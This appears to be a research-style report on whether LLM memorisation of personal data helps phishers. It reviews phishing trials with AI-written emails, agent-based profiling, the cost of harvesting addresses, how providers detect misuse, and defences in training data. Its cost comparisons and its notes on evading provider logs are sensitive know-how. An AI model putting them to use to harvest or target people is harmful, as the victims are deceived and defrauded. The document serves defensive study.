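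At least eight people contacted Fernando between August and October. One woman asked about the price of a laser treatment, and a man wanted a used mountain bike. Others rang about a delivery of mangoes in Toledo and about where to get a car cleaned. Most of the people whose source Fernando could find out had got his number from Gemini Flash. The exception was a Russian man looking for work as a cook, who had got it from ChatGPT as the number of a restaurant.

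Purely random invention cannot explain the calls Fernando received, so something made his number far more likely to come up than most. Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits and begin with 6 or 7, so there are up to 200 million of them. If assistants had made up a million such numbers at random and somebody had called every one, Fernando would have had about a 1 in 200 chance of receiving a single call.

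Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026), which summarises a report in the Spanish newspaper *El País*, gives two theories of how the models came to produce the number. The engineer, Fernando, has had it since 2021 and suspects it used to belong to a company. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thinks it may have appeared on business websites and become part of the training data. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests the models may have generated it without having seen it connected with a business. Language models do not produce all digits equally often, so some combinations recur. Google also said the number might be made up.

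Petrini's theory explains why models from two companies gave the same number, since both could have trained on the same old pages. It does not easily explain why they gave it for a pharmacy, a clinic, a bicycle shop and a restaurant, unless the number had appeared on many unrelated sites. Hernández-Orallo's theory accounts better for the variety of businesses, but it requires Gemini and ChatGPT to favour the same nine digits. That is plausible if the number has an obvious pattern, which readers cannot check because Fernando has not published it. An ordinary web search for the number found nothing, so it is less likely that the assistants found it through a live search, although they may have used a page that has since disappeared.

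Google and OpenAI could search their training text for the number. If it is there, the surrounding text should show which businesses used it. Petrini says that European data protection law lets Fernando ask both companies to remove the number.

None of this would have helped anyone who wanted to reach Fernando, because the assistants never connected the number with his name. The people who contacted him were in more danger. The woman who asked about laser treatment sent a stranger her name, her photograph and a description of her medical condition. The pharmacy's customer believed she was writing to a company that owed her money. A criminal with that number could have asked for her bank details to process the refund, and she would have had little reason to be suspicious.

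## Whether personal details make phishing work, and where else attackers can get them

The pharmacy customer who wrote to Fernando trusted a stranger because she was already expecting a refund. A phisher has to create that trust, and personal details may help. Researchers test this by sending people harmless phishing emails and counting how many click the link, though a click does not always lead to a loss. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) reports a trial at a large university in which 40 of the 315 recipients in one college clicked and 15 went on to enter data.

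### Two small trials at universities

In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding, Schneier and colleagues emailed 112 students an offer of a gift card from a coffee chain. One group received an existing phishing email, and a second received one written by GPT-4. A third received an email the researchers wrote using the V-Triad, a set of rules for deceptive messages drawn from real examples, and a fourth received one they wrote with GPT-4 and the same rules.

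A year later, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues automated the whole process in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). They recruited 101 people around universities, who expected marketing emails. For half of them, split into two groups, a program searched the web to build a profile of each person and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write an individual message. In one of these groups, a researcher could correct the profile or the message before it was sent.

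| Message | Clicked, 2023 | Clicked, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 19–28% | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 69–79% | 54% |
| Written by AI | 30–44% | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 43–81% | 56% |

The lower figures for 2023 include everyone, and the higher ones leave out people who may never have read their email. Each group had only 25 to 28 members, so GPT-4's lead over the ordinary phishing email in 2023 was a difference of about three people. The 54% in 2024 is compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 72%. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the second trial, gives the same rates.

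The 2023 trial is weak evidence on whether personal details help, because everyone in a group received essentially the same email. In 2024, the experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, about research openings for students of any subject. It did as well as the AI's messages, which drew on each person's projects and interests, so an offer that suited students in general was apparently enough. However, about 40% of those who explained their reaction in the AI groups said that the personal content made them trust the message, compared with about 20% in the experts' group.

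The low rate for ordinary phishing emails is also hard to interpret, because those emails differed from the others in subject as well as wording. Subject strongly affects click rates. *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018) describes a trial, run before language models could write such messages, in which three emails on different subjects each went to 450 students. The click rates were 42%, 45% and 78%.

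### A trial with 7,741 university employees

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested far more people. The Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany made the trial part of its compulsory phishing training. Employees could not opt out, but the university told them in advance that test emails would come, and the researchers recorded clicks anonymously.

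The researchers searched the web for each employee's email address and found public information linked to 4,010 of the 7,741. Language models turned this information into profiles and wrote individual emails to 3,310 people. A researcher used the same kind of information to write individual emails to another 100. Everyone else received a generic email, either a survey invitation written by GPT-4o or a password warning that people had written for earlier training. The generic groups included 600 randomly chosen people with public information, which allows a fairer comparison. The table gives clicks as a share of delivered emails.

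| Message | All recipients | Only recipients with public information |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) |
| Personalised by a researcher | 24 of 99 (24.2%) | 24 of 99 (24.2%) |
| Generic, written by AI | 65 of 1,735 (3.7%) | 18 of 264 (6.8%) |
| Generic, written by people | 79 of 1,918 (4.1%) | 14 of 283 (4.9%) |

The paper gives 10.0% for the AI's personalised emails because it divides by the number sent. It reports that personalisation multiplied the click rate by 2.74, while BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a statement from one of the institutes involved, gives 2.4. Both figures probably overstate the effect, because about 85% of the people who received a generic email had no public information linked to their address, and these people clicked less. Some may hardly have used their accounts, since only 83% of the emails to this group were delivered,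 compared with 95% for the others.

Among people with public information, the personalised emails drew 1.5 times as many clicks as the generic AI email and 2.1 times as many as the generic email written by people. The first gap is uncertain, because if the two emails were equally effective, chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. The personalised emails' advantage over the two generic emails taken together is about 1.8 times and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

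The two generic emails had similar click rates, so fluent AI writing made little difference by itself. Czybik and colleagues report that the earlier university trial, which also used generic emails, found AI-written ones about as effective as human-written ones. The gain therefore came from something about the personalised emails, but not necessarily from the personal details. Most of the personalised emails were about conferences, seminars and collaborations, while the generic ones were about a survey and a password. An attacker who knew only that somebody worked in a chemistry department could have sent an invitation to a chemistry conference.

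The researcher's emails did more than twice as well as the AI's, with a plausible range of about 17% to 34%. The researcher spent seven minutes on each person and used the same invented senders as the AI. How well the writer uses the information seems to matter at least as much as having it. The AI's emails came from fairly small models running on the researchers' own computers, so a current commercial model might narrow the gap.

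### More information did not bring more clicks

Czybik and colleagues also divided the people with public information into three groups by the length of the profile the AI had written about them. The last column of the table combines the two generic emails.

| Length of profile | Personalised by AI | Generic |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest third | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| Middle third | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) |
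| Longest third | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |

Personalisation roughly doubled the click rate for people with short and medium profiles but made almost no difference for those with the longest ones. The researchers suggest that the models used long profiles badly, paraphrasing the facts and departing from them. Their measurements support this only weakly, because the typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a shorter one.

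If people with a large public record were more careful, they should have clicked less on the generic emails too, but these small groups show no clear sign of that. Perhaps they receive so many genuine conference invitations that they ignore most of them. Whatever the reason, a phisher who already knew a little about these employees would have gained nothing from the extra facts.

The absolute rates may not apply elsewhere. The university had trained and warned its staff, which probably reduced clicks, but it had also set its spam filter to let the test emails through.

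### Adding details one step at a time

Measuring the effect of personal details alone requires keeping everything else about the message the same. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) came closest to this in *Engineered Persuasion*. They asked 180 US workers for details of their jobs and had GPT-4o write eight phishing emails for each person. Two emails mentioned only the workplace, the next two added the person's name and job title, the next two also added their responsibilities, and the last two also added a colleague and a shared project. The participants saw the emails in random order and said what they would do with each.

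The odds that a person would choose to open the link rose by 28% with each added level of personal detail, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. For example, if 20% of people would click on the least personal message, about 34% would click on the most personal. Ratings of how convincing the messages were rose less, by about 2.4 points out of 100 per level. The same model wrote every message and each person judged all four levels, so neither the writer's skill nor differences between people can explain the trend.

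But the participants knew that every message was a simulated phishing email, and people who say they would click may not do so in practice. They had also supplied the details themselves, so the information was correct and up to date. They became suspicious when the model got something wrong or used a detail in a way that did not fit how their workplace communicated. A phisher who relied on memorised text would often get details wrong, because such text is often out of date.

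Francia and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment, SpearSim, in which people who knew more about a target deceived more recipients than people who knew very little. Like their own study, it suggests that personal details help when the writer uses them well.

None of these studies sent real recipients the same message with and without personal details, partly for ethical reasons. Francia and colleagues did not want to send deceptive emails about real coworkers to people's workplaces, and *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), which built messages from social media posts, measured how suspicious they looked to other readers instead of sending them to the people they described. There is fairly good evidence that messages relevant to someone's work get more clicks, but much weaker evidence on whether private or obscure facts increase clicks further.

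### Reading details from web pages

A language model can collect a person's details by reading them from a page, without having memorised them. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures*, gave ten models personal profiles and asked for eight kinds of information. On 100 invented profiles, GPT-4 got 100% of the email addresses and 98% of the phone numbers right, counting only exact matches.

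Real pages were harder. On the web pages of 100 professors at four US universities, some of whom had disguised their contact details, GPT-3.5 scored 81% for email addresses and 72% for phone numbers. Gemini Pro scored 91% and 94%. These scores may slightly overstate how well the models extract details, because some pages lacked an email address or phone number and the scoring apparently gives credit for correctly reporting that one is missing. GPT-3.5 scored 100% on email addresses for a set of 19th-century physicians, who had none. The models still outperformed older methods such as keyword search in almost every test. Liu and colleagues also tested ways of hiding details from the models.

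In those tests the model already had the right page. An attacker has to find it first, but this can also be done by agents, which are models that can run searches and open pages by themselves. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) reports that agents built by Kim and colleagues in 2025 collected email addresses with 95.9% accuracy and phone numbers with 71.4%. In the 2024 trial by Heiding and colleagues, the search program produced an accurate and useful profile for 88% of people, found little about 8%, and described the wrong person for 4%. The program had an advantage because participants had told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field.

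*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without web access on the same thirty computer scientists, who had agreed to take part. The researchers gave each system only a person's name and institution, then checked every fact by hand. The table shows some of the results.

| Method | Facts per person | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Five models without web search | 3 to 8 | 0% to 7% |
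| GPT-4o with web search | 8 | 71% |
| GPT-4o with web search and longer reasoning | 9 | 92% |
| The researchers' agent, using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% |
| The researchers' agent, using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% |

Without web search, the models gave almost no correct facts about these people. Refusals explain part of this, since three of the five models declined at least 70% of the requests. But DeepSeek V3 never refused and GPT-4o refused only 10%, and neither got a single fact right. With ordinary web search switched on, none of the models refused, but not all were accurate, and DeepSeek V3 got only 3% of its facts right.

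The agent found about six times as many facts as the human experts, but it also returned about 7 wrong facts per person using Gemini and about 21 using GPT-4.1. An attacker who put a wrong fact into a message might lose the recipient's trust. Computer scientists leave an unusually clear public record, with publication lists and university pages, so the same agent would probably find much less about an accounts clerk like Dana Whitlock.

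### Memorised text beside the other sources

Besides searching the web, attackers can buy personal data from brokers or use databases that other criminals have stolen and circulated. None of these studies measured how well those two sources work for phishing, so the table's entries for them are based on how the data originates. The entries for memorised text and web search are based on the studies.

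| Source | Accuracy | Freshness | Coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised text | Real details mixed with many invented ones | As old as the training text | Mostly people whose details appear many times | Usually a single item, such as an address |
| Web search | About 80% to 93% of facts correct with a good agent | Current pages, along with some old ones | About half the employees in Braunschweig | Dozens of facts about people with a public record |
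| Data brokers | Varies with the broker's own sources | Depends on how often the broker updates its records | Broad in countries that allow the trade | Often home addresses, phone numbers and relatives |
| Leaked databases | Good if the company's own records were good | Fixed at the date of the leak | Only that company's customers or staff | Can include orders, account numbers and passwords |

Memorised text is worse than web search on all four counts. Its worst weakness for a phisher is probably inaccuracy. Makhlouf and colleagues could confirm only a small share of the addresses that GPT-J produced, whereas in Braunschweig the mail system accepted 95% of the emails sent to addresses with public information attached.

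Brokers and leaks are better sources of details that people do not publish. At least some of the current home addresses that Grok gave Futurism's journalists came from a broker. A leaked customer file would be even more useful to a phisher, because it shows which company the person deals with, and so which company to impersonate. Old leaks go out of date, but a person's mobile number or private email address can stay the same for decades.

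### What memorisation could still add

An attacker gains very little from a language model that has memorised work email addresses. The attacker can often copy an address from the employer's website or work it out from a colleague's address, as Huang and colleagues' pattern-copying program did. The model would help only with an address that follows no pattern and can't be found by searching.

Some addresses are hard to find elsewhere, but models are unlikely to have memorised many of them. An address is hard to find when it appears on few pages, and the audits of open models found that models rarely memorise an address that appears only a few times in their training data. The addresses a model is most likely to have memorised are therefore usually ones an attacker could find without it.

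One exception is a page that has disappeared. Suppose Dana once posted on a hobby forum whose software added her private email address to each of her several hundred messages. A model developer collected the forum's pages for training before the forum closed. A search engine might no longer find the address, but a model could have retained it because it appeared so often. She may still use it, since people change private addresses less often than jobs.

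Even then, the model may not be the only remaining source, because web archives and other copies can remain after the original page is gone. Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe cases in which AI search services kept showing people's profiles, including phone numbers, after those people had deleted the original posts.

Another exception is public text that search engines never indexed, such as documents, old mailing lists or bulk downloads, which a developer may have included in a model's training data. The Enron emails, for example, contain thousands of addresses, many repeated often enough for a model to learn them. Anyone who knew about such a collection could download it, but an attacker using a model would not need to know that it existed.

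The most serious exception is a model fine-tuned on private records, such as Corrow's correspondence with its suppliers. Search engines and brokers don't have that correspondence, and leaked databases don't either unless somebody has stolen it, so the model might be an outsider's only way to see any of it. Francia and colleagues found that such details, which fit a person's current work, made messages more convincing. These records are also far more recent than the pre-training text.

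The size of the first two exceptions is unknown, but a simple experiment could measure it. Researchers would take the correct addresses that a model produces, remove those that a naming rule would give, and search for the rest on the web and in the databases available to criminals. Any addresses they could not find would be the model's real contribution. Audits of memorised contact data have checked whether an address was in the training text, and in some cases whether it could be guessed, but none has checked whether an attacker could have found it more easily elsewhere.

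## What harvesting costs, how it can be detected, and what attackers have done

An attacker who can get addresses from several sources will compare their costs. In 2023, Chen and colleagues paid less than $20 to fine-tune the smallest Llama 2 model on Microsoft's Azure service. Querying the fine-tuned model cost $0.00067 per 1,000 tokens, so a thousand short questions would cost a few cents. But the attacker also pays for wrong answers, and then has to separate them from the right ones.

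### The cost of one correct address

Let *F* be the fixed cost of preparing the model, *q* the cost of asking about one name, *N* the number of names tried and *p* the share of answers that are correct. The cost of each correct address is then

$$C = \frac{F + Nq}{Np}$$

If testing one answer costs *v*, and the attacker tests them all, this becomes

$$C = \frac{F + N(q + v)}{Np}$$

Suppose preparing the model costs 20 dollars, the questions cost almost nothing, and the attacker tries 1,000 names. The table shows the results for two levels of accuracy. The checking costs of 1 cent and 10 cents per answer are assumptions, chosen to show how much checking matters.

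| Share correct | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Cost per correct address, no checking | With checks at 1 cent | With checks at 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 700 | 300 | 3 cents | 4 cents | 17 cents |
| 3.7% | 37 | 963 | 54 cents | 81 cents | 324 cents |

Nobody has achieved either result, because the figures come from different experiments. The 20 dollars was the cost of fine-tuning Llama 2, which then gave no correct Enron addresses. The 70% is GPT-3.5's score and may include many guesses, while the 3.7% is the score of the largest GPT-2 model on addresses outside Enron. The names in those tests also came from text that the models had, or probably had, been trained on. An attacker working from an ordinary list of names would get a lower share of correct answers, because the list would include many people who were not in the model's training data.

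Trying more names spreads the fixed cost over more addresses but does not reduce the checking cost per correct address. With 10,000 names at 3.7% accuracy, the cost before checking falls from 54 cents to about 5 cents per correct address. Each cent spent on checking an answer still adds 27 cents to the cost of a correct address, compared with 1.4 cents at 70% accuracy. A login page that does not reveal whether an account exists makes checking harder, which hurts an attacker with an inaccurate source much more than one with an accurate source.

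An attacker who wants to reach only Dana Whitlock, however, pays the whole 20 dollars for one answer, which is probably wrong if the model is no better than GPT-2. Paying again would not help if the model never retained her address.

Even so, none of these sums would deter a criminal who hopes to get one large false invoice paid, so defenders can't rely on expense to prevent the attack. Cost matters mainly because attackers may be able to get personal data more cheaply from other sources.

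### Guessing or buying addresses instead

An attacker could instead guess addresses. The pattern-copying program that Huang and colleagues tested costs almost nothing to run once the attacker has the addresses of a few of the target's colleagues. At its success rate of about 47%, it would supply about 470 correct addresses from 1,000 names. If each check costs 1 cent, a correct address would cost about 2 cents, half the price of one from the model that is right 70% of the time. If each check costs 10 cents, the model would be slightly cheaper, at 17 cents per correct address compared with 21, because it produces fewer wrong answers.

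That comparison overstates the model's advantage, since the program might also have found many of the model's correct addresses. If all 470 of the program's addresses were among the model's 700, the 20 dollars would have bought only 230 extra addresses, at about 9 cents each before checking. Outside Enron, where the naming pattern helps less, the program might have missed almost all the addresses the model got right. When Chen and colleagues put examples in the prompt, which is a rough stand-in for guessing, GPT-2 Large got almost none of these addresses right. But the correct addresses outside Enron cost 54 cents each, and the model gave 963 wrong ones along with them.

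The same calculation gives a break-even price for bought or stolen lists. A list that costs less than 3 cents per working address would be cheaper than the model even in the favourable case, and one that costs less than 54 cents would be cheaper in the unfavourable case. If a seller charges 2 cents per entry and only half the addresses still work, each working address costs 4 cents. A list may also include an employer or phone number with each name, while the model in this example supplies only an address.

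### Where harvesting leaves traces

An attacker who uses a fine-tuning service has to register, pay, upload examples and send questions, and the provider can record all of this. If he does the same work with an open-weight model on his own computer, the developer has no log of it. The table shows who could see each kind of trace.

| Trace | Fine-tuning service | Open-weight model on the attacker's computer |
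|---|---|---|
| Account and payment | The provider | Nobody, unless he rents the computer |
| Training examples | The provider | Nobody else |
| Questions and answers | The provider | Nobody else |
| Tests of addresses and bounced mail | Login and mail services | Login and mail services |

The training examples are probably the most revealing trace of harvesting. A file of names paired with email addresses has some innocent uses, such as training an assistant on a company directory, but it is unusual enough to justify a closer look. In 2023, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on such pairs through both OpenAI's and Azure's services without being blocked, and described the services as "totally unprotected". They later found that OpenAI was screening uploads to its experimental GPT-4 fine-tuning service.

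The questions also form a pattern, because a thousand requests for addresses may differ only in the name. But that many requests would not stand out by volume. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report from the company that makes Claude, describes a campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba to train its own models on Claude's answers. At its peak the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or about a thousand every 30 seconds. Anthropic could also recognise a fixed instruction that Alibaba added to each request. A provider looking for address harvesting would likewise have to look at what customers ask.

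Account records can help a provider connect separate activities. Anthropic traced 273 fraudulent accounts to another Chinese developer, Zhipu, and 16 accounts to two linked units associated with Iranian security agencies. But the name on an account is not always the user's. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes attackers who register accounts automatically and switch between them. Other attackers steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a paid service. Anthropic reports that one political hacker worked for a month entirely on stolen keys, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. A company that checks its bills for use it does not recognise may be the first to notice that its key has been stolen.

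Whichever model an attacker uses, he leaves a trace in bounced mail, because mail systems commonly reject messages to addresses that do not exist. If he sent mail to all 1,000 addresses in the 3.7% example, most of the 963 wrong ones would probably bounce, though some would reach a different person. A burst of messages to invented employees therefore suggests that the sender has a poor list. It does not identify the source of the list, because a bad naming rule or an old database would produce the same bounces.

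A single employer may see too few messages to notice a campaign. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) describes an automated campaign that reached more than 67,000 users at 42,000 organisations in under three hours, an average of fewer than two per organisation. A company that handles mail for thousands of organisations is much better placed to recognise such a campaign than any one of its customers.

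A provider can sometimes see only part of an operation. In a case from Mali, Anthropic found that a consultant, who probably worked with the state intelligence service, had used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system could generate a dossier on any phone number, using models that ran on its own computers. Anthropic could see the consultant's programming work on Claude, but it would not have received any record from those local models of the people they profiled.

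### How attackers research their targets

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic publish accounts of attackers they have caught or tracked. These accounts give better evidence of how attackers used models than of how much difference the models made.

Attackers were using models to choose and study targets by late 2025. That November, Google reported that state-backed groups from North Korea, Iran and China were misusing its Gemini models at every stage of their operations, including reconnaissance and writing phishing messages. The Iranian group APT42 used Gemini to research targets and invent convincing identities, according to *Google warns of rising AI use by state backed hackers*, iAfrica's summary of Google's next report, from February 2026. A North Korean group, UNC2970, used it in a similar way against people connected with defence. In the February report, Google said it had not yet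 seen such groups gain abilities that fundamentally changed the threat.

The May report comes closest to showing an attacker ask a model for the kind of information this research covers. Google observed attackers asking models who reports to whom in particular departments of large companies, especially finance, internal security and human resources, and asking about the companies' outside partners. Such answers would tell someone planning invoice fraud whom to contact at Corrow Pumps and whose name to use. In another case, an attacker tried to find out the exact make and model of a prominent target's computer, and asked the language model to collect photographs of the target using it.

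Google does not say whether the models answered from memorised text or searched the web. Either is possible for a large company with well-known executives. Any useful information about ordinary staff seems more likely to have come from a search, because memorised details go out of date when people change jobs. Google also does not report how many requests there were or how many of the answers were correct.

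Anthropic gives a clearer account of where one group got its data. It describes a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was consistent with public reporting on the group known as Midnight Blizzard. The group used AI to collect information from public sources and build lists of people to phish. It also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, and combined the hotels' guest records with data from guests' devices to choose more targets. Hotel records show where guests are staying now, which a model could not have memorised in training.

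### Sorting and searching stolen data

In Anthropic's cases, which date from December 2025 to August 2026, attackers got personal data mostly from break-ins and used models to help obtain and organise it. They took far more data than researchers have extracted from any model. The Russian group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Chinese-speaking hackers took names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

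Another group of cases involved people whom Anthropic suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. One French-speaking suspect ran a program that gathered email addresses from organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. He also combined several stolen French databases into a service that customers could search. One database held about 400,000 records from a telecoms company, including bank account numbers. The address harvester was mainly used to obtain login credentials, but a phisher could use the searchable records directly, because they link named customers to a company and an account.

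The political hacker who used stolen keys built something similar in spring 2026. He targeted European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked. With Claude's help, he wrote a search engine for stolen data and loaded it with tens of millions of rows. Visitors could search by name for people connected with the political movement he opposed. He was the only person who worked on the service, which also had to match records from different thefts and convert phone and identity numbers into a standard form.

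In these cases the model made stolen data easier to use, whether or not it had memorised anything about the people in the data. Someone who already has a leaked customer file will find a search tool that puts each person's records together more useful than another list of email addresses.

Personal data can also move from users' conversations into training text. Anthropic found that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot had sent their own users' conversations to Claude and used the answers to train models. The conversations contained names, email addresses and company information for hundreds of people. It is unknown whether any of the resulting models memorised those details. A model that did might contain private information that no search engine could find, but most people's details would probably appear too few times for it to retain them.

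### Writing and sending the messages

Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (April 2026) reported that attackers were making AI a routine part of their work, from reconnaissance to what they do after a break-in. The benefits it lists include faster research, better-written lures and help sorting stolen data.

According to Anthropic, the Russian operation used a model to automate much of its phishing campaign. Automated procedures registered web domains, set up mail servers, sent the messages and watched for victims, and people stepped in mainly to adjust those procedures. The group mainly tricked people into approving its access through a genuine sign-in page, and took mail from at least eight organisations this way. That mail could supply the current, private details that make the next message believable.

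Criminals also used models for long conversations, in which a victim who believes in the relationship may reveal far more personal information than a model could have memorised about them. Anthropic found a network of fake dating apps that used Claude to keep conversations going across thousands of invented characters. In August 2026, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI had banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia. The criminals had used ChatGPT for romance fraud, false investments and messages impersonating police.

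Anthropic describes an espionage case in which a Chinese-speaking user collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, most likely to recruit Uyghurs in Syria as informants. Claude turned the messages into profiles that identified people with money troubles or relatives still in Xinjiang. It then helped draft tailored approaches to them in Syrian Arabic and translated their replies. This was recruitment rather than phishing, but it is an example of what Makhlouf and colleagues call inference, because the model worked out people's weaknesses from text that the user supplied.

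Figures for the growth of AI phishing are harder to interpret. *'Organised crime operating like a tech startup'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a 1,380% rise in AI-enabled attacks by EvilTokens, a group that sells phishing tools to other criminals, and says AI allowed the group to personalise messages to an unprecedented degree. A rise of that size can start from a very small number, and it is not evidence of how the group's customers obtained personal details. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026), published in November, reports a sharp rise in email phishing at the end of September, but it counts attacks of all kinds and does not measure how many used AI or memorised data.

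Public authorities have mostly issued warnings. NL Times' *AI increases the dangers of phishing and cyberattacks, says Dutch data authority* (2026) reports that the Dutch regulator urged organisations in July to improve their security immediately. Heute's *Afrikanische Cyberkriminelle nehmen Europa ins Visier* (2026) reports that Interpol has also covered criminals' use of AI in a report. Such warnings matter for policy, but a general increase in risk is not evidence that attackers get addresses from any particular source.

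### Has anyone phished with memorised data?

There appears to be no documented case of a criminal phishing people with personal data that a model had memorised. The closest is Google's account of attackers asking for company hierarchies, but the source of the answers is unknown. In published cases where the source is identified, the data came from public web pages, stolen databases, hacked mailboxes or material that the attacker gave to the model.

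The absence of cases is some evidence that memorised data is not yet important to attackers. It fits the costs worked out above, since people who can steal hundreds of thousands of current records have little reason to fine-tune a model for a few hundred old addresses. It is most informative about fine-tuning services, because an attacker would have to give the provider a file of names and addresses, and a provider that checked for such files would have a fair chance of noticing.

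It is much weaker evidence about other methods. Each company mainly sees abuse of its own products and can report only what it detects. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found, so somebody asking for a few email addresses might never appear in such a report. Companies also choose their subjects. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, is about Russian and Iranian propaganda, so it doesn't show how often phishers use ChatGPT. None of the companies can watch an open-weight model running on a criminal's own computer, where he would also have the most freedom to fine-tune it.

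Victims cannot supply the missing information either. If Dana receives a false invoice, neither she nor Corrow Pumps can tell from the message whether the sender got her address from a model or a website, or guessed it. Even the provider of a hosted model could tell only by connecting one question in its logs with an email sent later from somewhere else.

A decoy address could provide more direct evidence if Corrow fine-tunes a model on its own mail. Before training, Corrow could add an invented employee to the mail, with an address that follows no pattern and appears nowhere else. The address would have to occur many times for the model to retain it. If a phishing message later arrived there, the most likely explanations would be that somebody had extracted the address from the model or stolen the training files.

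## Defences in the training data and the training process

It is hard to prove that a phisher got an address from a model, so it is best to protect Dana Whitlock before a model learns her address. Developers can change the training text or the way the model learns from it. They can also try to remove an address from a trained model, but this is less reliable.

### Leaving out sources and repeated passages

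The simplest defence is to leave out whole sources that are rich in personal data, such as people-search sites. The developer then doesn't need software that can recognise every address on them. Leaving out such sources probably explains why Llama 2 returned no Enron addresses after fine-tuning. But the developer loses everything else on the excluded pages, and the defence doesn't protect people whose details appear on ordinary pages, as Dana's might on a supplier's contact page.

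Developers also use software to find repeated passages and keep only one copy of each, because a model is far more likely to memorise text that appears many times in its training data. According to *Merlin* (2026), a 2022 study by Lee and colleagues found that removing exact repeats cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes another 2022 experiment, in which researchers retrained models on text without repeats and found a considerably lower privacy risk. Removing repeats takes few resources and tends to make models better at handling new text.

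Deduplication protects contact details less well than it protects long passages. On the hobby forum that added Dana's address to each of her messages, only the short signature repeats, so software that looks for long repeated passages would keep every copy of the address. Near-copies also add to memorisation, at about 0.8 times the rate of exact copies, according to a 2024 finding cited in *Merlin*.

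Developers also put some repeats back on purpose to give good sources more weight. In *VaultGemma* (2025), a report on a small open-weight model, Google says that a single document could enter the training mixture up to seven times, although documents from most sources entered fewer than three times.

### Finding and masking personal data

Masking software looks for personal data in the training text and replaces what it finds with a neutral marker. Some programs use pattern rules, such as one that detects email addresses by looking for characters followed by an @ sign and a domain. Others use a trained model, which also uses the surrounding words. A detector's recall is the share of real items it finds, and its precision is the share of its detections that are correct. The F1 score combines the two and is 1 for a perfect detector.

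In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free detector small enough to run on a laptop. In the model card, OpenAI (2026) reports 98% recall and 94% precision on a large collection of artificial text. It also tested how much the detector relies on context by presenting items alone and then with a description just before them, such as "This is my home landline number". In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) reports an outside test on 32 datasets. The table combines OpenAI's context test with Uppala's results on English customer support messages.

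| Type of data | Recall, item alone | Recall, description before it | F1 on customer support messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 96% | 100% | 0.98 |
| Phone number | 32% | 92% | 0.92 |
| Person's name | 89% | 99% | 0.39 |
| Postal address | 21% | 41% | 0.30 |

The detector is best at email addresses, which are also what a phisher needs most. It often misses a phone number unless the text identifies it as one. The low scores for names and postal addresses in the last column may partly reflect false alarms, which damage the training text but don't expose anybody. Across all types of data in those messages, recall was 84% but precision was only 46%.

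The detector also misses items with unusual formatting. Recall fell to 63% when OpenAI put odd spaces inside the items, and to 67% when it spelled out digits as words. But the detector found 98% of addresses and links in which words replaced the dots and @ signs, a common way to hide an email address from harvesting programs.

Detectors do worse on text unlike their training data. On a set of medical and legal questions, Privacy Filter's recall was 80% and its precision 41%. The precision figure is somewhat unfair, because the dataset treats only details about the person asking as personal data, so a correct detection of anybody else's name counts as an error. Fine-tuning the detector on a tenth of the dataset's training examples raised both figures to 96%. A company could do the same with labelled samples of its own mail. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) reports that another recent detector, used without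 such tuning, found 72% of the personal data in legal text and 68% in medical text.

Results also vary by language. Uppala measured an F1 of 0.40 for names in English news and encyclopaedia text, but 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian. Many of those names probably belong to public figures, whom the detector is meant to ignore, but that would lower the English score too. OpenAI's own tests on artificial sentences gave much better results for other languages in the same scripts, with recall of 86% in Arabic and 89% in Russian.

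Older tools can be much worse. *REDACT* (2026) found that Presidio, a free Microsoft program that many organisations use, caught only 7% of the most sensitive items in a multilingual test, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) checked tutoring transcripts that a company had masked and found 159 names that Presidio had missed. About 65% of the 4,648 masked messages had something masked that was not personal data. In a mathematics lesson, such masking can remove the numbers a pupil is asking about.

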